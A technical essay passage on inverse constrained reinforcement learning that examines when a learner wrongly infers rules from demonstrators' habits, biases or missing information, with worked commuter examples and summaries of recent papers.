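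A theorem by Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, comes close to making the hypothesis true by definition. They call a cost function feasible if it makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. They prove that if the demonstrator never takes an action with a positive advantage, meaning one that would earn more reward than the demonstrator's usual behavior, then every feasible cost function must assign that action a higher cost than what the demonstrator does.

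From the station, the courtyard saves two minutes over the canal and the high street saves one, so every feasible hard constraint closes both. Yue, Li and Liu similarly prove that, with a soft constraint, the demonstrator must have used up the budget if any available action would have earned more. A learner that accepts this framework has to infer that the forgetful couriers cross the bay exactly as often as they are allowed to.

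However, wasting time in permitted places can't by itself lead the learner to infer a false hard constraint, although choosing the wrong places can. Suppose the commuter also stops on a bridge for a minute to watch the boats. The same walk without the stop uses only places and steps that she uses too, so any ban on places or steps that excluded it would also exclude hers. Such a ban therefore can't explain the extra minute.

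### Restricting the candidates

Skalse and Abate's proof about discount factors fails if the learner can rule out one of each pair of rewards that differ only by a loan, such as 90 now for 100 later, without ruling out the true reward.

Constraint inference already imposes a restriction of this kind. Yue, Li and Liu prove that every feasible cost function has the form

c(s, a) = A(s, a) ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next states),

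where A is the advantage, ζ sets the size of the cost for each action, and V is the total future cost from a state. The terms in V have the same form as potential shaping, so they are where a loan could hide. For hard constraints, V is zero everywhere and the loans disappear. They return for soft constraints, but only up to a limit. Since costs can't be negative, V is at most the largest single cost divided by 1 − γ, which is ten times that cost at a discount factor of 0.9. Loans among unrestricted rewards have no limit. The costs also depend on the state and action but not on the outcome, which rules out the fair bets behind the theorem on transition probabilities.

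The formula is proved for hard constraints, and for soft ones when the demonstrator is deterministic. Because of it, the negative proofs about rewards don't transfer directly to constraints, but this doesn't prove that constraint inference is safe. A wrong discount factor still changes the advantages, as it did for the shopper, but here the user knows the nominal reward and can recalculate p for a range of plausible discount factors before trusting a ban. If p hardly changes, an error within that range doesn't matter.

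Restricting the candidate constraints can also exclude the true one. Suppose nobody may cross a lobby after six in the evening, and 80% of people would cross it if they could. A learner has 50 recordings from the daytime and 50 from the evening, and it considers only bans on single places. The first daytime crossing permanently rules out a ban on the lobby. Letting a single visit rule out a ban protects against false bans, but here it also makes the learner miss the real one, however many evenings it records. If "the lobby after six" had been a candidate, the 50 evening detours would have provided 80 nats of evidence for it.

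### Errors in the nominal reward

Suppose the commuter takes the canal because she enjoys it as much as saving three minutes. If the nominal reward included this, the model's probability for the courtyard would drop from 66.5% to 24.5%. Ten mornings by the canal would then multiply the odds of a courtyard ban by 17 instead of 57,000. The calculation is the same whether we call her enjoyment of the canal a pleasure missing from the nominal reward or a bias missing from the demonstrator model.

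This equivalence holds generally in a fixed environment, because the Boltzmann model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. For every biased person with such a policy, an unbiased person with a different reward would behave identically. A user who is confident about the demonstrator model but guesses the nominal reward is no better protected than one who is confident about the reward but guesses the model.

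It also means that a wrong reward can be good enough for constraint inference. Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and estimates the value of the market from the shopper's trips while both roads are open. As before, it concludes that the market is worth about 0.7 instead of 10. But with this value it correctly predicts that the shopper goes to the market 6% of the time, so if the shopper later avoids the market road, the learner will give that evidence the right weight.

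The two errors cancel only if the situation stays the same. If the shopper starts two steps from the market instead of ten, with the kiosk still one step away, an unconstrained shopper would almost always go to the market. The learner's model gives this a probability of only 16%. If the road is now closed, each trip to the kiosk provides 15 nats of evidence for the closure, but only 0.17 nats under the learner's model.

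Estimating the reward and the constraints together from the same recordings doesn't solve the problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out, infinitely many combinations of the two can explain the same trajectories. Some methods they review get a single answer by assuming that the reward and the constraint are weighted sums of known features, or by separating a task reward from a remainder that stays the same across tasks. These assumptions select one explanation without showing that it is true.

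David Lindner and colleagues take a different approach, which Liu and colleagues also describe. Their learner needs no nominal reward because it permits only mixtures of what safe demonstrators have done. If a rule limits the average amount of some feature, such as energy per trip, and every demonstrator respects the limit, then any mixture of their behavior respects it too, however biased they are. But the learner treats everything else as unsafe, so it may do very badly on a new task. For example, a robot that learned this way from the commuter alone would never leave the canal, even if its task required it.

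### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even perfect demonstrators may not reveal the rule they follow. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so a competent driver is never 30 metres from a wall at that speed. The only rule is not to hit the wall, but recordings of the driver would look the same if a second rule prohibited being that close at that speed.

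Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint inference recovers this larger set, called a backward reachable tube. It contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure states themselves. The proof first shows that avoiding the wall and avoiding the whole tube lead to the same best policies. Anyone who enters the tube will hit the wall, so a driver who avoids the wall must avoid the tube. The wall is part of the tube, so a driver who avoids the tube also avoids the wall.

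The second step concerns a learner that scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio between how often an unconstrained agent visits it and how often the demonstrator does. The unconstrained agent visits every state at least occasionally, and the demonstrator visits every state except those in the tube, so the score is infinite inside the tube and finite outside it.

Qadri and colleagues state the theorem for a demonstrator that maximizes reward plus entropy, which is much like being Boltzmann-rational. But the second step requires only that the demonstrator visit every state outside the tube and none inside it. As long as that condition holds, a wrong β or nominal reward doesn't change the conclusion. A demonstrator with a false belief may not meet the condition. A driver who thinks the brakes are weaker than they are, and so always leaves 60 metres, produces the same recordings as one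 whose brakes really are that weak.

Qadri and colleagues tested how closely a practical algorithm approximates the tube. They simulated two versions of a car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, one with less than half the other's control over speed and turning. For each car, they trained demonstrators on about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, inferred a constraint, and compared it with a tube computed numerically from the known obstacle. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the inferred constraints resembled the tubes in both cases. They attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations didn't cover.

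This also makes real data harder to interpret. Part of the gap that Gaurav and colleagues inferred between cars on German highways may reflect what the cars could do rather than a separate rule about distance.

Qadri and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone transfers the constraint to another vehicle, so the effect is a matter of argument. If the second car has better brakes and can stop in 25 metres, a constraint learned from the first car makes it stay 15 metres farther from the wall than it needs to. They also argue that moving a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one makes the second too cautious, but that doesn't seem to follow. Strong brakes can stop a car wherever weak brakes can, so a weakly braked car that avoids the wall never enters the other car's tube, and the transferred constraint doesn't restrict it any further.

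The planner must still take the weaker brakes into account. If a controller treats the 25-metre boundary as safe and starts braking only there, the car with weak brakes hits the wall at about 12 metres per second.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every inferred constraint forbids. With enough variety in the dynamics, the set of forbidden states should shrink toward the real obstacle. With human demonstrators, this method would remove false constraints that come from habits only some of them have, but not those that come from a habit they all share.

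### When the learner has the wrong dynamics

*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) shows experimentally that inferred constraints can become much less reliable, and lead to unsafe movements, when the system operates in an environment whose dynamics differ from those of the training environment. Its method trains a policy to stay safe against an opponent that represents errors in the assumed dynamics, then adjusts the constraints until the learner's policies match the demonstrations. This worked in discrete and continuous environments. The method allows for optimal and noisily optimal demonstrators, so it addresses errors about the environment rather than the demonstrators' biases.

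For rewards, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a tight limit on how much performance a maximum-causal-entropy learner loses, based on the distance between the learner's dynamics and the expert's. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative theorem, which concerns how the inferred reward ranks all policies, because a learner can rank most policies wrongly and still choose one that performs well.

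Yue, Li and Liu prove a comparable limit for constraints. For every cost function that is feasible in the real environment, there is a feasible one under the learner's estimates that differs from it, for a hard constraint, by at most

(largest cost / smallest positive advantage) × (error in the advantage).

The error in the advantage in turn shrinks with the errors in the estimated dynamics and in the demonstrator's estimated policy. This proves that small errors have proportionally small effects when inferring constraints, but the limit on those effects can be too loose to be useful. At a discount factor of 0.95, the formula multiplies an error in the average value of the next state by 38. If that error is 0.01 and the smallest positive advantage is 0.1, the limit is 3.8 times the largest possible cost, so it excludes nothing.

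A small error in a cost can also be a large error in a constraint. Suppose the two aisles in the room are equally good and everyone happens to use the left one. The learner slightly underestimates how often people slip in the right aisle, so it expects walking there to be equivalent to 10.99 metres instead of 11. The right aisle then seems better by 0.01, so every feasible cost function must give it some positive cost. That cost may be tiny, as the theorem guarantees. But a hard constraint requires the total cost to be zero, so any positive cost closes the aisle. The false ban makes almost no difference to a robot while the left aisle is open, but leaves it with no permitted route when something blocks that aisle.

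## Which observations separate avoidance from prohibition

Some observations can distinguish a bias from a constraint when neither more of the same data nor a better value of β can, because they come from situations where the two predict different behavior. For example, if everyone uses the left aisle, watching a thousand more walks won't show that the right aisle is open. Blocking the left aisle for an afternoon would, because people would then use the right one.

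Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result implies that one can always invent a bias that keeps people out of a region in every situation, exactly as a ban would, so no observation rules out every bias. But the more the situations vary, the stranger that bias has to be.

| Observation | If people avoid the region out of bias | If the region is off limits | The two still agree if |
|---|---|---|---|
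| The same people before the rule existed | They avoided it then too | They used to enter it | The habit began when the rule did |
| The same people on other tasks | They enter when the detour costs enough | They never enter | The bias affects every task |
| A larger reward for entering | Visits increase | Visits stay at zero | The reward is too small, or people overlook it |
| People with other goals or habits | Somebody enters | Nobody enters | Everyone shares the bias |
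| Rankings of finished trajectories | Routes through the region rank as high as their reward deserves | They rank lower | The person ranking them shares the bias |
| Differences the recordings don't explain | They follow the person | They follow the circumstances, such as the time of day | Each person appears in only one set of circumstances |
| Visits to places known to be open | They differ from the model's prediction | They match it | The bias concerns only this region |

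### The same people before the rule existed

Scobee and Sastry call a nominal model a baseline if it describes a system at a time when someone knew it well. One example is the model they learned from walks without the obstacle. The constraints inferred from later recordings are then changes to the system since that time.

With a baseline, a user can estimate q directly instead of relying on p. Suppose a camera recorded the commuter on 40 mornings when the courtyard was certainly open and on 10 mornings since, and she took the canal on all of the last 10. If she never crossed the courtyard in the first 40 either, and every value of q was equally likely beforehand, the probability that she would avoid it 10 more times without a ban is

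(40 + 1) / (40 + 10 + 1) = 0.80.

The odds of a ban therefore rise by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 57,000 under the Boltzmann model. If she had crossed the courtyard on 20 of the 40 mornings, the odds would rise by a factor of about 425 under the same calculation, so using the baseline avoids inferring a false constraint and still allows a real one to be detected.

It matters that the user counts visits. Suppose the user instead fits β to the first 40 mornings, using a reward that depends only on walking time. That reward can't represent her habit, so the best fit is β = 0, which gives the courtyard a probability of one third. The next 10 mornings then raise the odds of a ban 58-fold.

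Something else may have changed along with the rule. If a café opened on the canal in the week the courtyard closed, the commuter might have switched routes anyway. Recordings of people exempt from the rule, such as residents with a key, would help, because the café would draw them away too. Walks recorded after a ban ends make a poor baseline, because people may keep avoiding the place long afterwards. For many rules, no earlier baseline is possible, since nobody can film how today's drivers would behave if speed limits had never existed.

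### The same rule across several tasks

A rule against breaking plates holds whether someone is making toast or washing up. In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning such shared constraints, using the example of an accident scene that every car must avoid wherever it is going. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) developed a version that works with neural networks in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*.

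Their method starts from a single task. Write J(π, r) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, J(π, c) for its total cost under a candidate constraint c, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. The learner looks for the policy that

maximizes J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every candidate c.

The learner should earn as much reward as possible while being at least as safe as the demonstrator under every candidate constraint. Kim and colleagues solve this as a two-player game. One player proposes the constraint that best separates the learner's behavior so far from the demonstrator's, and the other finds the most rewarding policy under that constraint.

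The game provably produces a policy that earns at least as much as the demonstrator and breaks the true constraint hardly any more often, even if the demonstrator is not optimal. But this guarantee doesn't establish that the inferred constraint is real. A learner that forbade both of the commuter's faster routes would still meet the guarantee, because walking by the canal is as safe and as fast as what she does. With only one task, the first player also has an incentive to forbid whatever the demonstrator didn't do.

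The multi-task version adds up the comparison over K tasks, which have different rewards but the same constraint and the same dynamics:

choose c to maximize Σ [J(π_k, c) − J(π_E,k, c)], summed over the tasks k,

where π_k is the most rewarding policy for task k that c allows. The search covers only constraints that the demonstrators respect on every task. For a hard ban, this means that a visit during any task clears the place for all of them.

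Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through walls, with a penalty of 1 for each step inside one, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. Each of the ten tasks had a start on the left and a goal in the rightmost column. A network trained on a single task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed, probably because neither rule marks a cell as open when only one demonstrator crossed it. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

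The demonstrators in this test planned with the true walls and had no habits, so the tasks filled gaps in coverage rather than exposing a bias. In two simpler tests, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrators' actions. The learner no longer recovered the constraint exactly, though its policy was as safe as the demonstrator's and earned more reward. Independent noise is the mildest kind of error because it eventually leads people into places that a habit would make them avoid.

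The number of tasks needed depends on the aim. To identify any constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues require as many optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 648 on a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must restrict each one. They consider exact identification too strong a goal and instead prove that, with enough tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a learner does about as well and as safely as the demonstrators, on average, on new tasks from that distribution. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks.

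### A habit that a second task exposes, and one that it doesn't

The commuter sometimes walks from the station to a bakery on the far side of the courtyard. The walk takes 2 minutes through the courtyard and 10 minutes around it. At β = 1, the model predicts that she will cut through 99.97% of the time if she is allowed to.

Suppose she takes the canal purely out of a routine that covers only her trip to work. On her first visit to the bakery she cuts through the courtyard, which rules out the false ban, however many mornings had supported it. Now suppose she doesn't know there is a way through the courtyard. She walks around it to the bakery as well, and the learner gains 8 nats of evidence for the false ban, about seven times as much as it gets from a morning's commute.

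A learner that considers routine, ignorance and a ban as possible explanations would handle this better. The detour to the bakery practically rules out routine. But as with the walkers who overlook the patch, it doesn't change the odds between ignorance and a ban, and neither does any further errand on which both explanations predict a detour.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues' network could learn people's planning bias only if they planned the same way on every task. When separating avoidance from prohibition, that consistency hides the bias. The same happens in Villin and colleagues' analysis when the expert pursues the same slightly wrong reward in every environment.

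The shared cause may be the demonstrator's equipment rather than their psychology. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes people who demonstrate as well as their equipment allows, for example using a joystick that switches between modes, from people who are free to make any move but make mistakes. If the joystick can't produce diagonal moves, no demonstration of any task will contain one, and a robot that could easily move diagonally may learn that it mustn't. Qadri and colleagues note that pooling tasks makes it easier to cover all the safe states, but if every task uses the same car, the inferred constraint will still reflect the demonstrator's dynamics.

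A user who can request new tasks should therefore choose ones in which the suspected bias would no longer affect the demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* instead chooses tasks automatically to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the constraint, which is efficient when the demonstrator model is right. When the model is wrong, the learner may assign a false constraint a probability close to one and so not select tasks that would test it.

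### Raising the incentive to enter

An experimenter can also keep the task the same and change how much people gain by entering the region. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) provides a framework for this by splitting a person's reward into a task-specific part and a constant part. If the experimenter knows and varies the task-specific part, they can gradually infer the constant part from the person's choices.

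Suppose the courtyard is open but the commuter dislikes its pigeons as much as 5 extra minutes of walking. With β = 1, she crosses it on 1.3% of mornings. A voucher worth 5 minutes to her cancels the dislike and raises this to 66.5%. She would then have only a 0.4% chance of avoiding the courtyard five mornings in a row, so if she does, the odds of a ban over a dislike rise by a factor of about 240. A stronger dislike would need a larger voucher, so the test can only rule out preferences up to a certain size.

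The right incentive depends on the suspected bias. The short-sighted shopper, with a discount factor of 0.6, takes the open road to the market on 6% of trips. Raising the market's reward from 10 to 20 increases this only to 8%, because the reward is still ten steps away. An experimenter who expected a large effect would wrongly conclude that the road is closed. Letting the shopper start two steps from the market would increase it to nearly 100%.

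Offering a reward can also spoil the test. Someone who hears of a voucher in the courtyard may reasonably take it as permission to go there, and a large enough payment can persuade people to break a rule they would normally keep. If the rule protects them from injury, nobody should run the test. Ordinary events provide safer evidence. If people still won't cross the courtyard when roadworks close the high street and the canal floods, they probably have a strong reason.

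### Demonstrators who differ from one another

When nobody enters a region, that is stronger evidence of a ban if the people avoiding it have little else in common. Suppose half of all commuters overlook the courtyard, and the rest cross it 66.5% of the time if it is open. If it is open, the probability that one person avoids it on all ten walks is 50%, since that person may be one of those who overlook it, so ten such walks only double the odds of a ban. The probability that ten unrelated people all avoid it on one walk each is 1.8%, so the odds rise 57-fold. A learner that treats all walks as independent draws from one Boltzmann model would count the two sets of recordings as equally strong evidence.

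Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (Shah and colleagues, May 2026) takes an unlabelled mixture of trajectories, such as those of the simulated people who preferred grass or rocks. It repeatedly estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type of demonstrator, refits each type's preferences, and then forbids the unvisited cells whose removal most increases the likelihood of all the trajectories together.

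On a five-by-five grid, the inferred map had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator. If each cell counts as either 0 or 1, that is less than one wrong cell out of 25, compared with about six and nine. Modelling the two types separately seems to explain little of this gain, since the error over the 50 repetitions was 0.027 with only one type of preference and 0.023 with two. The improvement may come from learning the reward instead of fixing it in advance, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes.

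These demonstrators differed only in what they wanted, so the results don't show how well the method works when demonstrators have different biases. Adding a third type of demonstrator with a reason to visit the cells wrongly inferred to be forbidden would correct the error, but adding more demonstrators who prefer grass would not.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use variety in demonstrations differently. Their learner is permitted only mixtures of demonstrated behavior, so each new kind of safe behavior in the demonstrations expands what it may do. The method doesn't need to distinguish regions people avoided out of habit from those they avoided because of a rule, since the learner stays out of both.

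### Ranking finished trajectories

Someone who never thinks of walking through the courtyard can still recognize that the route would have been fine. Judging a route takes less planning than finding one, so a person's rankings of routes can be free of a bias that affected their demonstrations.

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask a person to sort trajectories into a few groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The learner knows the nominal reward and has to infer which features carry a penalty and how large it is. It assumes that the probability of preferring trajectory i to trajectory j is

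exp(βrᵢ − m) / (exp(βrᵢ − m) + exp(βrⱼ)),

where rᵢ is the average reward per step, including any penalties, and m is a margin. A larger m requires a larger difference in reward to explain the same preference. The person gives only rough guidance about the margins, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is about four times the gap between good and bad. Sorting is also quick compared with judging pairs. Three groups of 60 trajectories imply 10,800 pairwise comparisons.

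In a simple navigation task with true penalties of 10 and 100, the method identified both penalized regions, and tuning the margins brought its estimates closer to the true penalties. Papadimitriou and Brown also hid a limit on how far two simulated robots could run. The table compares their results with those of Gaurav and colleagues' method.

| Robot | True limit | Squared error with rankings | Squared error without rankings |
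|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 8 | 0.073 | 69.74 |
| Ant | 10 | 0.20 | 103.37 |

The errors in the last column mean that the inferred limit was off by more than 8 units for the cheetah and more than 10 for the ant, which put it close to where the robots started. But the ranking method received 100 good and 100 bad trajectories for each robot, while the other method received 200 that were all presented as good, although some broke the rule. Much of the difference in results may therefore come from the labels. Rankings also require somebody to produce examples of violations, and avoiding that is the main attraction of positive data, though a simulation or a line on a map may be enough.

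A ranking can't distinguish a rule from a strong dislike, because both put the route through the courtyard last. A person who wrongly believes that the courtyard is closed will also rank that route last. People may also rank routes by more than safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats preferences as an unknown mixture of several objectives, whereas Papadimitriou and Brown assume that everything except the penalties is known.

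### Information missing from the recordings

The couriers who avoided the loading bay because they were pushing trolleys had a good reason that the camera didn't record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much such information might be missing. In its example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, a standard learner infers that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

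The method first fits one reward to all the recorded behavior and freezes it. It then gives each trajectory its own small adjustments to the reward, with a penalty on their total size, until the actions look nearly optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much hidden information the behavior would require.

One test used simulated navigation, where a hidden variable decided whether the agent turned left or right at a junction. The shared reward matched 67.9% of the actions near the junction, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The average size was 1.2 for one hidden choice, 2.7 for two independent ones, and 1.1 for two junctions that depended on the same hidden variable. The next table shows the results for a simulated cancer treatment and for real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure.

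| Data | What the learner sees | Actions matched by the shared reward | With adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
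| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments shrink as the learner sees more of the relevant variables, and adding weak predictors hardly changes them. The better match is less impressive than it looks, because each intensive-care stay has its own 120 parameters. Benac and colleagues also assume that the experts are nearly optimal, and say that someone who trusts the records more than the doctors could prefer the other explanation. A large adjustment is therefore a reason to look for a missing variable, but it might equally reflect a doctor's habit.

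For constraints, the method helps only when behavior varies. If every courier avoids the bay, the shared reward can account for the avoidance in the first step, leaving nothing to explain. The method would be more useful for the lobby that nobody may cross after six. If the recordings didn't include the time, half of the people would cross and half would walk around for no visible reason, and the adjustments would cluster at the lobby. The user could then check whether each person sometimes crosses and sometimes walks around, which would point to a rule about time, or always does the same thing, which would point to habit.

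### Testing the model where the answer is known

Yang and Sibai (2025) assume in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* that an expert follows a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. They acknowledge that if the expert departs from the controller for any other reason, their method can wrongly classify the safe states that the expert avoided as forbidden. The demonstrators in their four simulations followed the controller, so this problem didn't arise. With real people, a user can check for the problem by comparing the predictions of the demonstrator model with people's behavior in places that are certainly permitted.

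The user picks several such places that the model expects people to visit fairly often, excludes those visits from any fitting, and compares the predicted number of visits with the actual number. Suppose the user knows that the high street in the commuter example is a public road. If the courtyard is open, the model predicts that the commuter uses the high street on 24.5% of mornings, so ten mornings without it have a probability of 6%. If the courtyard is closed, the prediction rises to 73.1%, and the probability of ten such mornings falls to about 2 in a million. Assuming the ban, which had seemed 57,000 times as likely as before, therefore leads to a very poor prediction about the street next to the courtyard. Neither version of the model describes this commuter, so the user should distrust what the model implies about the courtyard.

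If the algorithm were told that the high street is open, it would stop forbidding the street, but each morning would still add 1.09 nats of evidence that the courtyard is forbidden. Ordinary validation would not reveal the false bans, because they fit her canal walks perfectly. A good average score can also hide a failure in the one place that matters. In Benac and colleagues' navigation test, the shared reward failed at the junctions but matched almost every action elsewhere.

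A failed check can supply a rough correction. Suppose the model predicts that each demonstration will enter a region with probability p = 0.3, and 20 demonstrations all avoid it. The learner counts this as 7.1 nats of evidence for a ban. If people enter comparable open places only 5% of the time when the model predicts 30%, the user can put 0.05 into the formula instead. The evidence then drops to 1.0 nat, which raises the odds of a ban by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1,250.

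The correction depends on which places are compared. Someone who uses every street as the model predicts, but has never noticed the courtyard, will pass the check, and the learner will still wrongly infer that the courtyard is forbidden. The places in the check should therefore be as easy to see and reach as the region in question, but such places are hard to find for a courtyard behind an unmarked door.
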